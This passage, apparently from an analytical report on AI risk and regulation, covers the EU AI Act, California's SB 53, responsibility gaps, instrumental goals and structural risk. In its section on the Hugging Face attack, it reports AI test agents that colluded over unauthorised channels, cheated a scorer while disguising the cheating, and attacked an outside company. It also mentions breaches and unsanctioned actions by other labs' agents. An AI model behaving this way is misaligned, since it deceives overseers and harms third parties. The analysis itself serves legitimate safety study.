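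The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although the difference in each task could have been due to chance. Its members also got further through the procedures. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

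Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in handling cells and equipment, which is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. The results do make a very large effect unlikely for these novices with models from mid-2025.

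The results are less informative about later models, or about people who already have relevant skills. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even a participant who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

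Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it says it is hard to be sure the model has reached this level. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. But the models in the trial had also done well on such tests, and they did not make novices much better in the laboratory. When Anthropic had specialists use Mythos 5.1 to plan attacks, the biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors. The ratings were opinions about written plans, so a new laboratory trial with a 2026 model would be better evidence than either the ratings or the test score.

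The trial partly supports the instrumental view by showing that what a model can do depends on who is using it and what other resources they have. We therefore cannot judge a model's danger from a test score alone. But a developer that offers a model to millions of people does not know who will use it, so it has to plan for the trained biologist as well as the average novice.

### Europe's two tests

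The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT made them famous. The Act therefore has one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the provider's duties. Ng's argument is strongest here, because a small, old model can unfairly reject good applicants, and tests for catastrophic abilities would not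 reveal this.

The rules for the most powerful models apply whatever the models are used for. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

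A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the weights) times the number of tokens, the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be over it, although it would probably be only slightly more capable. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of danger, as Newsom said of SB 1047's threshold. Its advantage is that developers know it early. Pinsent Masons explains that they have to plan their computing before training, and must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they have. Capabilities only become clear through testing.

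The threshold also creates only a presumption, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider can contest it by showing what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some less advanced models may pose such risks because of how many people they reach, or because of scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to give it tools. The threshold is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, which answers much of Newsom's complaint about size.

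The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. So although the law originally focused on uses, it currently does more to regulate models.

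### A ban that covers both the maker and the user

From 2 December 2026, the July amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, because the EU decided that punishing users was not enough. Ng, by contrast, had cited American action against sexual deepfakes as a successful example of regulating an application.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans providers from marketing a system intended to make such images. It also bans them from marketing a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make them. An advertising agency that uses a generator without reasonable safeguards to draw furniture does not break the ban, though the generator's provider may have.

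The ban allows developers to build systems that can generate images. It also takes account of how they release a system, since a company that runs a generator on its own website can block abusers, while one that has published the software can do much less to stop them. The legislators gave each party a duty that it could carry out, which did not require them to decide whether the generator or its user was the real source of the harm.

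### Who pays when a product injures someone

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect that seems likely if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

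Suppose a company builds a medical app on a general-purpose model, and the app tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The patient can claim from the app's maker. If the model was a defective component, the patient may also be able to claim from its developer. The manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim just as much when someone else, such as a careless nurse, also contributed to the harm.

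The directive fills only some of the gaps. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help someone who loses a job because of a biased system. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Someone harmed by a hobbyist's free model may therefore have no claim against the hobbyist under the directive, even though nobody can withdraw the model.

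### California after the veto

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. Like SB 1047, it singles out models by computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All developers above that threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and explain what their assessments found when they release a new model.

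SB 53 is milder than the bill Newsom rejected. It does not require developers to be able to switch their models off, and it leaves them largely free to choose their own safeguards. Still, Newsom accepted a threshold much like the one he had criticised, now that crossing it mostly meant having to disclose information. California has also regulated uses of AI. In his veto message, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

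| Law | What it depends on | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk uses** | The purpose of the system | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| **EU AI Act, systemic risk** | The model's capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| **EU ban on abusive sexual images** | Purpose, or missing safeguards | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2026 |
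| **EU Product Liability Directive** | A defect that causes harm | Manufacturers, including makers of components | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer | 1 January 2026 |

These laws have good reason to use both tests. Whether a hiring decision is unfair depends on the setting, and the employer is well placed to notice it. Help with a biological weapon requires a rare capability, and someone seeking that help will not follow rules on use. Legislators can use both tests without deciding whether a model embodies values, just as they could require safer medicine bottles without settling that question. Bunge would have approved of the duties on developers, though he would probably have asked for more than published plans.

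Tests based on how a model is used do not work, however, when there is no user to regulate. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people misused it or if the model itself took actions that nobody had authorised. Unauthorised actions could happen during development, before any customer has the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

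## Are AI systems that act on their own still instruments?

When an AI system does something that nobody told it to do, people often say that technology is out of control. They may mean that one machine is acting without step-by-step instructions, or that nobody steers the development of technology as a whole. Either can happen without the other. A Mars rover can find its own way around rocks while a single space agency plans and funds the mission and can cancel it. Technological drift can produce sprawling suburbs that nobody chose, even if a person controls every car in them.

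Whether operators can control a machine and whether a society can reject a technology are separate questions, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, that does not support Ellul's theory, since the developer may still be able to shut the agent down and abandon the project. Similarly, Austria's refusal of nuclear power does not show that machines will do what their operators intend, because a vote that can keep a reactor from starting would not help the operators of a running reactor whose controls had jammed.

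Losing control of machines and losing control of technology's direction can still make each other worse. Heystee quotes a 1949 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that machines able to learn from experience might come to act against people's wishes and would then be hard to bring back under control. A machine that resisted attempts to switch it off would leave people less able to steer technology, and a company that fears its rivals may give its machines more freedom than it thinks wise.

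### Thermostats, missiles and AI agents

An instrument serves someone else's purpose, by means that person chose or could at least foresee. An agent, in the minimal sense engineers use, selects the means to a goal and adjusts them as circumstances change. It need not be conscious or have wishes of its own.

| | Who sets the end? | Who selects the means? | What can it select from? |
|---|---|---|---|
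| **Thermostat** | The householder | The designer | Heating on or off |
| **Guided missile** | Whoever fires it | The missile, within the designer's limits | Courses to the target |
| **AI agent** | Whoever writes the task | Mostly the agent | Almost anything a person could do with the same computer |

A thermostat is plainly an instrument, but a missile is a less clear case. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, counts a missile's targeting system as an autonomous agent, along with robot vacuum cleaners and the programs that index the web, because they all act without supervision. The missile is also an instrument, however, because the person who fires it knows what it will do if it works, even without knowing which way it will turn.

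An AI agent is usually a language model that software runs repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser. Suppose a customer asks one for the cheapest possible flight to Lisbon. The customer has chosen the goal but foresees few of the steps the agent may take to reach it. The agent may compare prices, as expected, but it may also join a loyalty scheme in the customer's name or cancel another booking to free up credit.

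A thing can be both an instrument and an agent, as an estate agent is for someone selling a house. The instrumental view is harder to defend when people can no longer predict much about what a machine will do from knowing its purpose.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that machines of this kind can do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what happens only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
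2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If it does that and causes harm, the operator is responsible, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or replaces an expert who is not available.
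5. Society cannot do without these machines.

Normally, people who burn their house down with an ordinary candle are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias imagines a robot dog that tries out different ways of walking, discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer told it to gallop.

He thinks programmers gradually lose control. They can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. They can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it, and if it goes on learning by trial and error afterward, the test results may soon be out of date. Such a system has to make mistakes to improve, so its makers have to allow some.

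However, people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular accident. The owner of a vicious dog is responsible for the risk that it will bite someone, even without knowing whom. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, a developer who starts 10,000 runs should expect about ten failures, and can decide whether to start them. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors and so do not answer the question of responsibility. But the first step of his own argument requires only control, which is different from a guarantee against errors.

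He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning people of its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it closes much of the responsibility gap, because it makes someone answerable for putting the machine into use. The course notes *Responsibility gaps* similarly suggest that a commander who deploys a killer robot, knowing that it could commit a war crime, is at least partly responsible if it does.

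Some harm will remain even when the makers took every reasonable care and gave proper warning. Matthias accepts that this already happens with ordinary machines. If a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. A company that profits while other people suffer many such accidents would be new. The law can make the company pay without proof that it was careless, as Europe's product liability rules do. Matthias makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. A company can also owe the victims an explanation even when it does not deserve blame.

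Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines resembles the autonomy thesis. He supports the claim by saying that most citizens would not accept leaving tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis undone. That is a preference, and people who act on it have chosen to accept a risk. He also describes this as a choice in another footnote, where he says that society as a whole decides that the benefits of a risky technology are worth the risk. His argument about machines that nobody controls therefore does not show that people have no choice about using them.

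### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can control AI agents without predicting everything they do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it determines its own future.

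Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between capability and power. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a very capable system will gain power, so they try to align it, which means making it act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to go on increasing, but they would focus on keeping power away from the system. A chess program can be better than any human player and still be harmless if it can only move pieces on a board.

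Narayanan and Kapoor borrow many of their methods from other branches of engineering. If an AI agent pays a company's bills, for example, the company could give it an account that holds only a month's spending, block any payment above £5,000, and let staff cancel any payment within a day. Nobody would have to know how the model chooses what to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person either to approve everything without checking or to make the company lose to a less careful rival. These methods answer Matthias's argument about supervision, since people can limit and audit a machine that is too fast for them to follow.

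They also expect companies that control their systems poorly to do badly in the market. Uber had to sell its self-driving car unit and Cruise was due to close, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, did well. But they admit that a road accident is easier to trace to a product than harm from social media is, and that regulators have to act where customers cannot judge safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom's story of the paperclip machine in a similar way. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but then its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements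 settled whether it would.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that speculative risks form a category we can treat as less important. The asteroid case partly supports the second objection. While the chance of impact was still 2 per cent, people had good reason to measure the asteroid's path urgently, even though the danger turned out not to be real.

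In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said that risks are realised when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They added that a system cannot remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside it, and that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper they co-wrote, proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center. The difference matters for control because an agent that books the right flight nine times in ten may be accurate enough to be useful, but its owner also needs to know when it is likely to fail and how bad the failure could be.

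This instrumental view is more modest than the traditional one. Users don't have to foresee which means a machine will select, but they must be able to limit them, and the machine remains an instrument only while those limits hold.

### Goals that follow from other goals

Alignment researchers use the term "instrumental goals" for things that are useful for many purposes, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to explain why a system might pursue them without being asked.

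Aristotle thought that an acorn grows into an oak because of its own nature, whereas a bed has a purpose only because people make and use it for sleeping. Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed because their ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them, and an instrumentalist would say the same.

But once someone has set an end, other things become necessary for reaching it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. In the same way, Fourie argues, if developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then run it where computing power is scarce, getting more computing power may become necessary even though no designer asked for it and the system has not malfunctioned.

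How far ahead the system plans makes a difference. Suppose that an agent needs 10 minutes to get access to a second computer, which will then save it 1 minute on every task. The net saving over *n* tasks is

*n* − 10 minutes.

The agent would lose 5 minutes by getting the second computer if it had 5 tasks to do, but would gain 40 minutes if it had 50. This is why Fourie suggests shortening the period over which systems plan.

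Fourie thinks instrumental goals can also arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, two AI systems that are each harmless might interact in a way that neither developer planned. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals and not expect to eliminate them as they would bugs in a program.

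Fourie overstates the necessity. A house needs bricks, but the builder does not have to steal them and may leave the house unfinished. An agent that is short of computing power could ask for more or report that it cannot complete the task. What it does depends on its training and what its surroundings allow. Fourie has identified a tendency, and he acknowledges that evidence about it was limited when he wrote.

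Fourie would still recommend some of the same remedies as Narayanan and Kapoor, including limits on what a system can do. They disagree mainly about what we can conclude from a good test result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that pursues its goals in dangerous ways to fail early, when little is at stake. If Fourie is right, a system could behave well in every early test and then badly in a new setting, because the tendency to behave badly comes from the combination of the goal and the setting.

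### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on an extremely difficult test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their instructions. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

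*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the trouble began on 8 July, when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. It set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours. They soon had a way of cheating that worked across the test, but they wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they put much of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate. Some ended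 their own runs to collect information about the scorer for the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort. The investigators analysed the written reasoning of the agents that joined and found that their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. A model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of why it acts, but in this case the reasoning fits what the agents did.

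Communication made the agents much harder to contain. Suppose that each of 1,200 separate agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering some forbidden method. On average, 1.2 of them will have it. If one discovery is enough to inform them all, the probability that all 1,200 will have it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

and the average number rises to about 840. The agents are individually no more capable than before. A safeguard that is adequate for one agent may therefore be inadequate for a thousand that can talk to each other.

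The incident supports Fourie in some respects. OpenAI set the goal, and the agents pursued information, credentials and shared computing resources as means to it. The agent that started the message board also passed its work to another agent with a larger budget, so limiting how long each agent runs might not limit how far ahead the group can plan. Chance also played a part, since the agents might have had little reason to attack Hugging Face if they had understood the scorer. But the goal did not make the attack necessary. The online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that called the plan malicious and took no part.

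Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI and disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In separate tests with safeguards off, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If those actions had been scattered at random, we would expect them to affect about 18 runs, so an agent that took one such action was probably more likely to take another. We can infer little from these tests about how often products with safeguards would do the same, but about 8 per cent of runs is too many to dismiss as a one-off.

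### What the incidents mean for the tool view

These incidents are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them, and the victim was another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents on real computers is already a kind of deployment. That is reasonable, but it means developers deploy AI every time they run a serious test, and regulators who concentrate on customers' uses will miss these deployments.

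The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that dangerous systems will fail early tests. These agents did fail one, and OpenAI later stopped some of its work, much as the two would have predicted. But the harm happened during the test, so early tests protect people only if the system cannot escape them.

On the other hand, nothing in the record rules out that ordinary controls could have worked. The agents exchanged messages they should not have been able to, and no one at OpenAI noticed in time. Better isolation could have blocked the messages and better monitoring could have caught them, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both. But their remark that control is not particularly hard now looks too optimistic, since one of the best-funded AI companies in the world did not achieve it.

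We can also describe what happened without a responsibility gap. OpenAI may not have been able to predict this particular attack, but anyone who tests the hacking skills of thousands of agents can foresee that some may hack the wrong target. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If OpenAI's staff knew about this before July, they had a specific warning; otherwise, the company should explain why they didn't know.

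### A different model, test or set of incentives

People who place the risk in the model can point out that one model, which the investigators called the "highly-persistent internal model", did most of the damage. The investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. But comparing the two models also requires knowing how many of the agents ran on each. GPT-5.6 Sol was just as active per agent as the other model if it ran 5 per cent of the agents, but only a nineteenth as active if it ran half of them. A less persistent model might well have stopped when it could not solve its task, though persistence also makes an agent useful for long and difficult work.

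A different test might have prevented the attack even with the same model. OpenAI could have kept the agents from communicating or reaching outside systems, or had staff watch them more closely. It could also have told the agents how the scorer worked. That would have removed their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they might then simply have handed in their cheated answers, giving OpenAI a false picture of their abilities. We cannot tell which safeguard would have been enough, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. One reader in the online discussion complained about these terms and wanted the kind of access that American air crash investigators have.

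There is much less evidence about incentives. A laboratory that needed an outsider's permission to give thousands of agents a hacking test might have run a smaller one, or checked the isolation first. But a laboratory with no competitors could also have made this mistake, because this kind of test is new and few people have run one. Anthropic had similar trouble, which fits either explanation. It would help to compare laboratories that run similar tests under different commercial pressure, including government institutes with nothing to sell.

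As with the flawed design and the careless operator, we cannot use these counterfactuals to divide the risk between the model and the test, because changing either might have prevented the attack. Either change alone might also have been insufficient, since a persistent agent may find another way out of a better-secured test, and a less persistent one may still get out if the exit is easy to find.

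They are also little help in assigning blame. Nobody can sensibly punish a model, and OpenAI chose both the model and the test, so the company's responsibility is much the same whichever of the two we call the cause. Only an explanation based on incentives could extend responsibility to people outside OpenAI, such as its investors, competitors and the governments that left it to supervise itself.

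## Can institutions cause harm when the tool works and its users do no wrong?

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents did something their developer had not intended. But sometimes a technology harms people even though it does exactly what its owners bought it for and nobody uses it for a bad purpose. The fishing households with outboard motors were a simple case. If many of the risks of AI are like this, safer models and better-behaved users will not remove them.

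### Accidents, misuse and structure

In AI policy, the usual name for this is structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, such as by making fake videos to disrupt politics. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

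Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the categories of accident and misuse both lead people to focus on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies such as punishing the user or training the engineer. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects what people build.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. European armies relied on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped draw governments into a world war even though they mainly wanted to defend themselves and the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates structural risk but is weak evidence that such risk is common. Their example for AI is a system that tracks another country's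 missiles and submarines so well that the other country's government fears losing them in a surprise attack. That government might then escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

We can recognise a structural risk because the danger would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. By contrast, a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping one criminal might prevent misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

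Real cases are often mixed. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

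In their final report, published nine months later, American crash investigators found that the software had repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The crash therefore involved an ordinary technical fault as well as commercial pressure. Because one event can have several kinds of cause, the terms accident, misuse and structure are more useful for classifying causes than whole events.

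### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents because of how they are organised, even if competent people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

Perrow's theory depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. It has tight coupling if one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene.

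| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office: staff can see what went wrong and have time to fix it | Dam: failure spreads fast, but engineers can foresee how |
| **Complex interactions** | University: surprises are common, but people have time to recover | Nuclear plant: a surprising failure can spread before anyone understands it |

Perrow's main example was the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a lamp in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed that the valve was shut and that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. By his standard, Vajont was not a normal accident, because experts had argued about the danger for three years.

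Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can backfire, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. He also concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled is hard to manage well, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found that they ran for years with few serious accidents. Perrow could answer that an accident would happen eventually. But he didn't say how often to expect one, so a long safe record could never prove him wrong. His account of how accidents unfold is easier to test. If he is right, accidents should arise when small, individually reasonable actions combine unexpectedly, they should unfold faster than the people in charge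 can respond, and slowing the system down should help.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The most detailed study of the traders is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which uses records of every account that traded the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

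Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, which use computers to trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long. These firms soon began selling too.

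The high-frequency traders then bought and resold the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was therefore a very poor measure of how many contracts buyers wanted to keep.

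This mattered because the fund's program set its pace by volume. Suppose that ordinary investors trade 20,000 contracts in a minute. In the next minute the program tries to sell

0.09 × 20,000 = 1,800 contracts.

If high-frequency traders raise the volume to 60,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it tries to sell

0.09 × 60,000 = 5,400 contracts,

though nobody new wants to hold them. The figures are invented, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the program did increase its sell orders as volume rose.

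The E-mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

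Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to sensible levels by 3:08. The Dow Jones index had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, but closed only 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

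Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, they said the traders had contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they emphasised that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, whereas that of slower middlemen did. The three versions are compatible, because an unchanged pattern can still do damage in a falling market. Over the four days studied, the fast and slow middlemen together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, however well they behaved.

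These findings fit Perrow's description well. Two automated trading methods that worked on ordinary days interacted badly through a number that both affected. The fall spread to shares because other traders bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which usually keeps the two markets in line. The five-second pause loosened the coupling, and prices then recovered, though they might have done so without it. American regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these halts stopped trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares, a side effect of the kind Perrow would have expected.

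Not everyone involved was blameless. The fund company had sold as many contracts once before, over more than five hours, partly by hand and with attention to price. This time it sold them in about 20 minutes. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though many economists doubt that he could have caused a fall of that size.

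The fund company set off the crash that afternoon, and a more patient seller would probably have avoided it. But the market was already vulnerable. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep buying, so another large, hasty sale could have had a similar effect.

### Could people gradually lose influence?

The Flash Crash ended quickly partly because traders could see that the prices were absurd. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much slower process that might never produce such an obvious warning. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. If AI takes over the work, these institutions will no longer depend on people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

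Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving them. People have explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit influence, because institutions could get nothing done without their labour and judgement. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever lived without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need workers. A firm that can copy a trained AI system in an afternoon has less reason to wait years for a person to learn the job. Young people then have less reason to learn it, which makes replacing people even easier. Managers who check every decision may lose business to rivals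 who do not.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people decide how to spend 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000 units and people decide how to spend 100. They can buy more than before, but the share of output they control has fallen from 70 to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

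This argument is weakest on ownership. If shareholders receive the profits from AI, that leads to extreme inequality between people, but not yet to people in general losing power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some may in effect own themselves. Self-ownership may happen, but courts and legislatures would have to allow it.

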